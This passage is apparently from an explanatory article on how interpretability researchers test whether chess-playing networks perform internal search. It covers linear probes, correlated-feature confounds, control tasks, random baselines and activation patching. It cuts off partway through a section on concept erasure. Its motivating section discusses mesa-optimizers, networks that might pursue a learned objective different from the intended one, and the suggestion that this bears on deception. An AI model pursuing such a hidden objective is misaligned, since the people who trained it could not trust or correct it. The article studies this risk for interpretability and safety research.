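# Why internal search is hard to detect in neural networks with interpretability probes

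## What internal search is and what would count as finding it

Conventional chess engines choose moves by search, using a hand-written program that tries many continuations from the current position, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move whose continuations score best. Researchers have also trained neural networks that play strong chess without such a program. The network takes in one position, carries out a fixed amount of arithmetic, and outputs a move. It may have found a good move by internal search, which means considering alternatives and picking the best of them, or it may have recognised a pattern and played the move that usually goes with it. Telling these two apart is a problem for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

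These networks play well enough that internal search is a serious possibility. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer (the network design that also underlies language models) on about 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Memorisation cannot explain this, because virtually every new game includes positions that were not in the training data. The rating slightly overstates the network's strength, though. The same system rated only 2299 in a tournament among engines, which is one reason why *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the word "master" rather than "grandmaster" for players of this type. To choose a move, a small program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the highest score, so a comparison one move deep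 happens outside the network.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a cleaner case because it combines a network with tree search that can be switched off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that without tree search, Leela's policy network, the part that proposes moves, still plays at over 2600 on Lichess with one pass per position. External search adds a good deal of strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela policy network alone was rated 2292, while the engine with 400 simulations of tree search was rated 2858. If the network does search internally, that search helps it much less than external search helps the engine.

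A neural network computes in layers, each of which works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. These numbers, called activations, differ from input to input, whereas the weights are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. The Leela chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. A mechanism called attention moves information from one square's list to another's. Each layer in a transformer adds its result to the list it received, and researchers call the running total that passes from input to output the residual stream. The most common tool for reading it is the linear probe. A researcher picks a property, such as the square where a piece will land two moves later, and trains a weighted sum of the activations to predict it.

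Search, heuristics and look-ahead are easy to confuse. Search is a computation that considers several options, which need not be complete solutions, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to choose. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present input to an output without considering alternatives or consequences. For example, a chess network that has learned to recognize a knight fork and plays it on sight is following a heuristic. Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. A network that follows one forcing line to its end without comparing it to another line is looking ahead but not searching.

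Planning, the last of the four, is choosing an action by forming a sequence of future actions and evaluating its predicted consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning in the game-playing agent it examines. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting what they lead to, and let them influence its actions. Planning often involves search, but an agent could plan without searching if it formed a single plan, found nothing wrong with it and carried it out.

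### Why researchers look for it

Much of the interest in internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches possible settings of the weights. The paper's concern is that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, a "mesa-optimizer", with an objective that differs from the one it was meant to learn.

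Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where all the doors are red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would behave the same way in training, and would differ only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. But if the agent works by search, it has an internal standard for scoring its options, and a researcher who found the search might be able to read that standard.

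Finding internal search might also let researchers change a system's goal. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a trained system contains a general search process that takes its goal as an input, and an internal concept close to what people want from the system. Researchers with good enough tools could then find both and point the search at the concept. This would close the gap between the objective people trained for and the one the system pursues, although people would still have to pick the right target.

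Replies under the post challenge the first assumption. One commenter objects that search takes much more compute than heuristics: a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It could consider ten and choose the best, but then whatever produced those ten has already done most of the selection, and changing the standard for choosing among them may not change much. Another commenter points out that Stockfish's shortcuts for judging whether a move wins would be no use to a player who wanted to have as many pawns as possible. The counter-argument in the thread is that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in a maze whatever the destination. For a network trained only to win at chess, the Stockfish case seems the closer parallel, so finding search would not guarantee being able to redirect it.

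Firm evidence that a network does not search would also be useful. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a February 2024 post, points out that the absence of search would suggest a limited ability to generalise, which could make deception by the system less likely.

### Why the definition is hard to apply

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. This seems right, and it means that observing a network's behaviour can't establish whether it is an optimizer. The definition is also difficult to test with interpretability methods. Their paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer" by which to judge a given model. Two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger still called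 optimization "notoriously difficult to define".

"Searching for Search", a November 2022 post by Nicholas Kees and janus, discusses this difficulty. Some definitions of optimization describe a system that converges on a small set of target states from many starting points. The internal computation of an ordinary image classifier fits that description, because its layers gradually discard irrelevant detail and narrow an enormous range of possible pictures to a single label, but hardly anyone who worries about mesa-optimizers has this kind of process in mind.

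Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), had already argued that the word "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process can produce any option in its space, get feedback on how good that option is, and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one path through the world. For example, a heat-seeking missile steers using its sensors and cannot take back a turn. A thermostat is a simpler controller, with a sensor, a switch and a rule connecting them. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers selection but not control.

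A conventional chess program does both selection and control. It is a controller because every move it plays in the game is final, but it chooses each move through a selection process that considers thousands of moves it never plays. A chess network is a controller in the same sense, and the experiments have to determine whether it also performs selection internally.

The boundary between selection and control is not sharp, and Demski tries several ways of drawing it without being satisfied by any. The quality of feedback does not separate them, because tree search in chess is selection even though it relies on rough estimates of a position's worth, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He eventually suspects that the two terms may mark different kinds of analysis more than different kinds of object. *Searching for Searching for Search* blurs the boundary further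 by describing the thermostat as a search over two options, "up" and "down". The definition of search given above excludes the thermostat, since in a cold room it never evaluates "down". The definition does include a network that scores two or three moves with crude learned rules and picks the highest-scoring one, though this would be a small and poor search.

### What the options might be

Search is usually pictured as choosing among complete solutions. Monte Carlo tree search, the method in Leela's engine, generates moves, estimates how good they are, and spends more effort on the promising ones. Kees and janus argue that a learned search may look quite different. They count how many bits a process narrows the options by. Going from 2^N candidates to one is N bits of narrowing, which need not come from examining candidates one after another.

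A better description of the problem can make search more efficient. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, because they see a familiar group of pawns as one unit rather than as several separate pawns. This advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A concept like the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, is more abstract still, because it leaves out the exact squares. Search over such concepts has fewer options to consider, and a larger share of them are good. But it is also harder to detect, because the options no longer look like moves or boards, and the more tightly a network compresses a representation, the harder it is to distinguish from noise.

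Other bits come from constraints, the conditions that any solution has to meet. In chess, if the opponent threatens mate, every acceptable plan has to deal with the threat, so a player who looks for threats first can rule out many moves without inspecting each one. A network that worked like this would compare threats. It might not represent candidate moves until very late in the computation, in which case an experiment that looked for them in the middle layers would find none.

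*Searching for Searching for Search* adds more possibilities. A process can search for good outcomes and work backwards to the actions, search over intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze, or search over mixed groups of actions, outcomes and intermediate points that are not directly comparable. Search methods also vary. Random generation followed by pruning starts from many candidates, gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single one, and binary search starts with the whole space and discards half of what remains at each step. The post tries to cover all of these by defining search, roughly, as a process that starts with a set of options for actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly turns it into a new set, and ends by choosing one action. Its author thinks this definition captures whatever one could reasonably call search, but calls it useless because it doesn't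 tell researchers what to look for in a network.

The post's fallback is to look for parts. It lists ten substeps:

- generating new options, and eliminating old ones
- evaluating options with a score, or comparing them without one
- modifying, merging, splitting or rearranging them
- "thinking", which here means keeping the options and changing how the process considers the input
- selecting a subset, including the final choice

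Each of these is narrower than "search" and so easier to test for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports similarly narrow findings in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including parts of a model of how moves change the board and activations that resemble a score for actions.

Identifying search by its parts has two problems. First, the parts on the list overlap, as the post acknowledges. Merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could describe the same mechanism differently and both be right. Second, a network can perform one of the parts without searching. The post counts a substep such as evaluating as strong evidence of search, which seems too generous. Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in the current position, so it was trained to evaluate that position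 whether or not it searches. Evaluation begins to suggest search when the network applies it to several positions other than the one on the board.

The author had grown less hopeful by the time the post appeared. In the draft, written mostly in 2022, he or she recommended the search for substeps as an exciting approach. In the 2024 version, the author offers it only as a way to reduce the difficulty, and says the whole direction may be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing. The experiments in chess and Sokoban suggest that this view was too pessimistic, at least for domains where people know roughly what the options are.

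### Can a single pass search at all?

A transformer's design gives some reason to expect that it cannot search very much. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a network with 15 layers has 15 steps to finish, however hard the position, while a hand-written search can loop until it meets its stopping condition. The layers also do not share weights, so a transformer that needs an evaluation in layer 5 and again in layer 9 has to learn it twice, where a program would call the same function thousands of times. This makes algorithms with loops or recursion harder for training to find.

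The number of possible move sequences also limits search. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 sequences of three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. A 15-layer network could not plausibly enumerate and score them all. However, the restriction affects the depth of search more than its breadth. Each layer applies the same weights to all 64 squares at once, so a network could examine several moves in parallel even though it cannot examine them one after another.

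The restriction applies only partly to a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent has only three layers, but it runs through them three times with the same weights before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of memory would favour internal search and that pressure to compute quickly would work against it.

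They also gave an argument for why training might produce search despite the cost. Suppose that training has a total amount P of optimization to spend, and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the optimization that the network performs for itself on each input, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network capable of it. Whatever training has left over goes into ready-made rules, and it has to spread these over all N situations, while x applies in full to whichever situation comes up. The total for any one situation is then

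(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training does best with the x that makes this largest. A little more internal search is worth having as long as it costs training less than N times what it adds. In a game where almost every position is new, N is very large. The authors call this a toy model, and they note that the available computation puts a ceiling on x, which for a single pass through a transformer may be a low one. Still, they thought it plausible in 2019 that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now do play chess well in one pass. That counts as evidence of search only for somebody who already accepts that heuristics could not have managed it.

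*Searching for Searching for Search* draws a different conclusion from the limit on steps. It argues that a process with no fixed end cannot fit into a forward pass, so a network has to approximate it with a series of heuristics, and the network will therefore consist of heuristics whether or not it searches. That is true of the individual parts, but it leaves open how they fit together, in particular whether some produce options, others score them, and the scores affect the choice.

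### Four claims

"The network searches" is therefore too coarse a claim to test in one go. It helps to split it into four, each stronger than the one before:

1. Researchers can decode future moves or states from the network's activations.
2. The network uses them, so that changing them inside the network changes its output in the predicted way.
3. The network compares alternatives: it represents more than one option and evaluates each.
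4. The result of that comparison decides the output.

The first two claims amount to look-ahead, but search requires all four. Jenner and colleagues argue for decoding and use in Leela, but say they did not test whether the network compares different lines, "what one might call *search*". Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which partly supports the third claim.

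Move probabilities alone don't show that a network compares moves, because every policy network outputs a probability for each legal move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a queen capture gives immediate checkmate. A newer Leela network gave that move 28.8 per cent, a pawn capture 35.8 per cent and another queen capture 26.1 per cent. Deliberation among the three moves could explain these figures, but a collection of heuristics, each trained to favour a particular move, would produce the same kind of list.

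The fourth claim can fail even when the others hold. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors in a chess network can override its look-ahead, so that the network finds a good continuation but plays something else. The order of the claims also assumes that the options are future moves. A network that searched over threats on the present board could satisfy the last two claims, but a probe for future moves would have nothing to detect.

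Kees and janus saw three difficulties in getting evidence for claims like these. First, a probe can succeed by reading a feature that correlates with the one of interest, as when a probe for king safety picks up the number of pieces on the board. Second, changing one feature to see whether the network uses it is likely to disturb other features that depend on it. Third, an experiment often tests something narrower than the question behind it. For instance, it may test whether the network proposes candidates in a format that a linear probe can find, in which case a negative result provides little evidence about search in any other form. Kees and janus went on to propose recording many properties of a network at once instead of running narrow tests.

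## What a linear probe measures, and why correlated features pass

To build a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a label, which is something to predict about each input. In chess it might be whether the player to move is in check or how safe a king is. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations at one layer, and pairs each record with the correct label. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe has one weight for each activation, plus a constant, and it predicts the label by adding up:

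ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations and ŷ is the prediction. The researcher fits the probe by finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average squared difference between ŷ and the true label y. For a yes-or-no label, an S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability. The researcher then scores the probe on positions that weren't used for fitting, so that memorising answers doesn't raise the score.

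For yes-or-no labels the score is usually the share of correct answers. For numerical labels it is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0.

A high score shows only that a weighted sum of the activations at that layer predicts the label on inputs like the ones in the test. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that the score depends on the probe and the data used to fit it, as well as on the network and its training data. We can't tell whether a score of 87.8 is high or low without something to compare it to.

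A high probe score means that information about the label is easy to extract from the network's activations, not that the network added it. Anything that follows from the board was already in the input, and the network can only make it more accessible. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) compares this to an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is much harder for people to understand. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it succeeds when the network has already done any nonlinear computation the label requires. If the score rises from one layer to the next, the network has computed something related to the label, but it is hard to know what.

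A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may store the label in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum, or the probe may have been trained on too little data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a paper on probes for social bias in language models, proposes a detectability threshold below which failing to find a feature is only weak evidence that it is absent.

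### How a probe can read a feature that is not there

The following example is invented. Suppose that one layer of a chess network carries only the material count m, the total value of a player's pieces, and nothing at all about king safety y. Suppose also that m and y correlate at 0.9 in ordinary games, and rescale both so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of king safety is then

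ŷ = 0.9m

The unexplained part of y has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the probe reaches R² = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

The probe would account for 81 per cent of the variation in king safety on positions outside its training data, even though the layer does not represent king safety. Testing on new positions does not reveal the problem, because the correlation holds there too. Collecting more games would only make the 81 per cent estimate more precise.

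The mistake shows up in positions where material and king safety are uncorrelated but have the same means and variances as before. A probe fitted to these positions can do no better than predict the average, so its R² is 0. If the researcher reuses the old probe unchanged, it still predicts 0.9m, which now only adds error, and its R² is 1 − 1.81 = −0.81.

The same mistake is possible with labels about search. For example, the label might be whether the player will capture the enemy queen on the turn after this one. Players often do this with a knight fork: the knight moves to a square where it attacks both king and queen, the opponent has to save the king, and the knight takes the queen. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that half the positions in a dataset lead to a queen capture on that turn, and that a fork is available in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. A probe can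 then predict the capture with 90 per cent accuracy even if the network uses only a fork-detecting heuristic and represents no future moves.

To catch this, a researcher could collect only positions in which a fork is available, and in half of them let the opponent simply take the knight. The detector's output is then the same in every position, so the probe's accuracy drops to 50 per cent. But a network with a slightly better rule, which also checks whether the knight's landing square is defended, would pass this test without looking ahead either. In the extreme case, a rule about the present board would agree with the future move in every position, and no choice of positions could separate the two. Whether the network looks ahead would then depend on how it computes the answer and how it uses it, and a probe measures neither. Jenner and colleagues report a probe that predicts a later move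 in Leela with 92 per cent accuracy, but that accuracy alone does not show that Leela looks ahead.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The largest set of probes on a chess network comes from the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, would arrive at human concepts without ever seeing a human game. Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a network with tree search, but the study examines only the network.

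Some of the labels were components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, such as king safety, mobility and threats. Another 116 were written for the study, including simple facts such as whether a player has both bishops. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and most probes were fitted on 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 more. Repeating this at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training showed where in the network a probe could read each concept and when in training this became possible.

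Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe has many weights to fit. To prevent overfitting, each probe was trained with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The resulting sparse probe reads only a small part of the layer.

Many concepts were readable. For Stockfish's total evaluation, the longer 2021 version reports an R² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose quickly with depth and levelled off around the tenth layer. Some concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. The authors suspect that sparsity is part of the cause, since there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece and a sparse probe cannot cover them all.

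One label, whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, bears directly on look-ahead. Scores for it rose all the way through the network. The 2021 version concludes from this and related results that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead" in the network itself. The probe doesn't establish this, because a threat of mate is also a pattern on the current board, such as a queen and bishop aimed at the same square beside a castled king. A network could learn to recognise many such patterns without representing the mating move. The conclusion is still plausible, because AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that tree search prefers, and anticipating replies would improve those predictions.

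The study also seems to include a real case of a probe reading something other than its label. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In twelve of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it, while AlphaZero's network has more need to take it into account. McGrath and colleagues present this as a difference in how the two engines evaluate positions. It also means that a probe with a high score for one quantity was partly responding to another, which became visible only in the few positions where the two quantities differed.

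This study is the basis for Kees and janus's objection that a king-safety probe might be reading the number of pieces. The 2021 version similarly admits that its authors "cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself". A confounder is a correlated feature that the probe reads in place of the label. The journal version adds that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation.

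The study offers a partial check for the number of pieces. Each player's piece count is easy to read from the raw board, so a probe that relied on it alone would score about as well on the input as on a deep layer. This check doesn't work for the difference in material between the players. That difference is a weighted sum of what is on the board, but the sparse probes could read it only after the network was trained, and better in deeper layers, because reading it from the board takes more weights than the sparsity penalty allows. A king-safety probe that relied on the material difference would therefore improve with the network's training and depth, just as one that read king safety would.

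### Features the task does not need

Even if a probe reads the right feature, the network may not use that feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task where a chosen feature was useless.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers filtered a large collection of sentence pairs, keeping only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the networks for tense, using separate sentences in which tense varied.

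The probe scored almost the same on both groups. For the simplest network, which adds up a vector for each word, it scored 82.2 per cent after past-tense training and 82.4 per cent after ordinary training, where guessing would score 50. The results for the grammatical number of the subject and object were similar. Much of the score came from the word vectors, which came from an earlier system trained on other text. When the same network started from random word vectors instead, the tense score fell to about 61 per cent but was again nearly identical in both groups.

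They also built an artificial task in which they controlled even the vocabulary. The network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and they inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it in the network's activations well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain it when they have spare capacity.

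These were small language networks from before transformers became standard, and the probe was a small neural network with 200 hidden units rather than a linear probe. The exact figures may not carry over to chess, but the mechanism probably does, since a network with a residual stream passes information forward unless something overwrites it. In Leela, a feature that helps estimate the game's result need not influence the choice of move. Finding a future move in such a network with a probe doesn't show whether the network needed it to choose the present one.

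### Comparing with an untrained network and with the raw input

Researchers can put a probe's score in context by running the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does just as well there, the network's training cannot be the reason for its success.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should make this comparison routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the method made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Interpretability methods can produce something similar. Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random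 weights and fed it film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable.

A network with random weights transforms its input without erasing it, so different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with unfavourable reviews. The knowledge about film reviews comes from the labels used to fit the probe.

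The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher fits the probe on the trained network and on B random versions of it, counts the number n of random versions that score at least as well, and computes

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none passed this test. For parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), only the middle layers passed. The film result shows how misleading it can be to compare a probe only with guessing. BERT may still represent something about sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random versions was growing in the later layers, and a test with 20 comparisons is coarse.

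A related baseline is to probe the raw input, which measures how much of the label a weighted sum could predict without the network. In chess, this would catch the material example above if the probe could use all its weights. A random network is a stricter comparison in some respects, because it mixes the inputs in thousands of ways and some of these mixtures will happen to be useful for predicting the label.

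The AlphaZero study includes both comparisons. Its maps begin at layer zero, which is the input, and at training step zero, when the weights are random. McGrath and colleagues conclude that changes in a probe's score reflect changes in the network's representations. This seems right, but the changed representation can still be of a correlated feature. Detecting a fork takes a non-additive combination of piece positions, so a linear probe is unlikely to find forks in the raw board or a random network, while a trained network may well compute them. A probe for the future queen capture would then beat both baselines comfortably, even if the network contained only a fork detector.

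### Random labels and small probes

A probe can also score well by computing a feature itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. With enough capacity, a probe on the raw board could become a chess network, and its accuracy would not be evidence about the network under study. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

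"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, as an example. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

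On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally good at the real task, but very different on the control:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network probe memorised random labels nearly as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the neural network probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones.

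Selectivity can also show a difference between trained and untrained networks that is barely visible in accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on an untrained version of ELMo and 96.6 per cent on the second layer of the trained one, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network and more on something closer to grammar in the trained layer.

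The method assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because a different probing technique scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the technique itself could learn very little. If the activations already make word identity easy to use, a high control score may reflect the activations as well as the probe.

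Control tasks are also hard to apply to chess. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can memorise their labels, but nearly every chess position is new. The AlphaZero study labelled each position with a random number, and the probes scored zero everywhere. Probes of any capacity would almost certainly score zero on new positions labelled this way, so the result mainly confirms that no answers leaked from the fitting data into the test.

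A more basic limitation is that high selectivity does not rule out a correlated feature. The probe in the material example has a single useful weight and can memorise almost nothing, so it would do very badly on random labels. Its selectivity would therefore be close to its full score of 0.81, even though king safety is absent from the layer. This is a counterexample to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, which describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

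Researchers can also restrict the probe directly. When Hewitt and Liang limited their linear probe to ten intermediate numbers, its control score fell from 71.2 to 64.0, while its real score fell only from 97.2 to 97.0. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends looking at the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity rather than either alone, since it is easy to build a probe that does well on one by giving up the other.

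A small probe is less able to solve the task itself, but it has drawbacks. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of activations that marks the enemy queen's square whenever the player can capture the queen. These activations contain the complete answer, but a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and miss the rest. Sparse weights are also a poor guide to where a feature is. When several activations carry nearly the same information, a sparsity penalty picks among them arbitrarily, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out. Fitting the probe again on slightly different data could select different ones.

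### Breaking the correlation

The most direct control for correlated features is to change the data so that the suspected feature no longer predicts the label. For king safety, this could mean comparing only positions with the same material. A probe that relied only on material would then do no better than chance.

If suitable positions are scarce, shuffling labels provides a similar check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on language models. The probes predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and fitted a second set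 of probes, which could use only position to predict the labels.

The original probes did better than the shuffled ones in all 50 cases. The score was the probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one, and the original probes scored 0.284 higher on average for one model and 0.263 higher for the other. Position alone therefore can't explain the results.

The same procedure would reveal the problem in the material example. A researcher would group positions by material count, shuffle the king-safety labels within each group, and fit a second probe. Shuffling within groups preserves the correlation between material and the label, so the second probe would match the first probe's score of 0.81.

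This is stronger evidence than the other controls provide, but it only rules out features that somebody has thought of. The shuffling experiment controlled for position because position was already known to matter. In chess there are many candidate features, and patterns such as the undefended fork are much closer to the label than material is. Belinkov similarly points out that researchers have to choose in advance which properties to label, so probing is mainly useful when they already have some idea of what matters.

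Some features cannot be changed without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king, where moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Positions chosen to break a correlation may also be unlike the games the network learned from, in which case a low score could mean that the network handles unusual positions differently.

### Why no probe score shows use

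None of these controls can show whether the rest of the network uses the information a probe reads, because a layer's activations depend only on the input and on the layers up to that point. If a researcher deleted all the later layers, or replaced their weights with random numbers, the probe's score, selectivity and advantage over every baseline would stay exactly the same.

Probing several layers still doesn't show whether the network uses a quantity. In AlphaZero, probe scores for threats and material peaked in early layers and then fell. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses these quantities in intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them in another form. They may be right, but scores would also fall if later layers overwrote a quantity that nothing had used.

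*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) directly shows that a probe and an output can depend on different parts of a network. The paper traces which components of two small language models contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's answer. Removing components that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse, but the answer never changed in three of the four settings and changed a quarter of the time in the other. Removing components that mattered only to the answer changed the answer every time and had little effect on the probe.

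That experiment could distinguish the two because it altered the network instead of only reading its activations. A probe can help with such experiments because its weights define a direction in the activations. Researchers can erase that direction, or shift the activations along it, and see whether the output changes.

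## Interventions that test whether the network uses a feature

In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. Suppose a probe on a chess network finds a feature marking the square a knight will reach two moves from now. The researcher can alter that feature and see whether the network still plays the move that prepares the knight's jump. Unlike a probe's score, the result depends on the later layers.

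Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe what this adds with a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict refusal? If so, a probe can decode refusal from that layer.
- Intervention: does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, edits at that layer affect refusal on the prompts tested, though this may not be the only mechanism or work on new prompts.
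- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not settle a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to claim more than the method had established. They blame unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. In a typical case, researchers patch some components, see the behaviour change, and then call those components "the" circuit.

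A researcher can run a chess network repeatedly on the same position, changing one set of activations each time. This shows exactly whether the change alters the network's move. It is much harder to determine whether the network would have moved differently had it computed that its king was safe, because the researcher must decide what else would then have been different.

### Patching, ablation, erasure and steering

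Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect. In chess, these could be two positions with the same knight fork available, except that in the second a pawn guards the square where the knight would land. Following the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher would:

1. Run the network on the first position and save its activations.
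2. Run it on the second position, but overwrite the activations at one layer and square with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output has moved towards what the network gives for the first position.
4. Repeat this for other layers and squares.

The choice of inputs determines which components the experiment can reveal. This pair would reveal those that respond to the pawn, but not those that only detect a knight on the board.

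The clean run uses the position where the fork works, and the corrupted run uses the other position. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can find different components. For example, the network might play the fork only if component A detects the knight's jump and component B detects that the landing square is safe, with both detections failing in the corrupted run. Noising either component would then stop the fork, but denoising A alone would not restore it, because B would still be corrupted. If A and B were instead two independent ways of finding the fork, denoising either would restore it, and noising only one would have no effect.

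Denoising can also make a late component look more important than it is. The component's saved activations already contain the results of everything before it, so restoring them can restore the behaviour even if the computation that matters happened earlier. In the extreme case, patching the whole final layer always reproduces the clean output.

Ablation needs no second input. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and checks what the network can no longer do. This also tests necessity, but less precisely, because it removes all the information the component was carrying. If an ablation stops the network from playing the fork, it might have removed the information about the pawn or the information that there was a knight.

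Erasure tries to remove one concept and leave the rest. If v is a direction of length 1, erasing it from the activations a gives

a′ = a − (v·a)v

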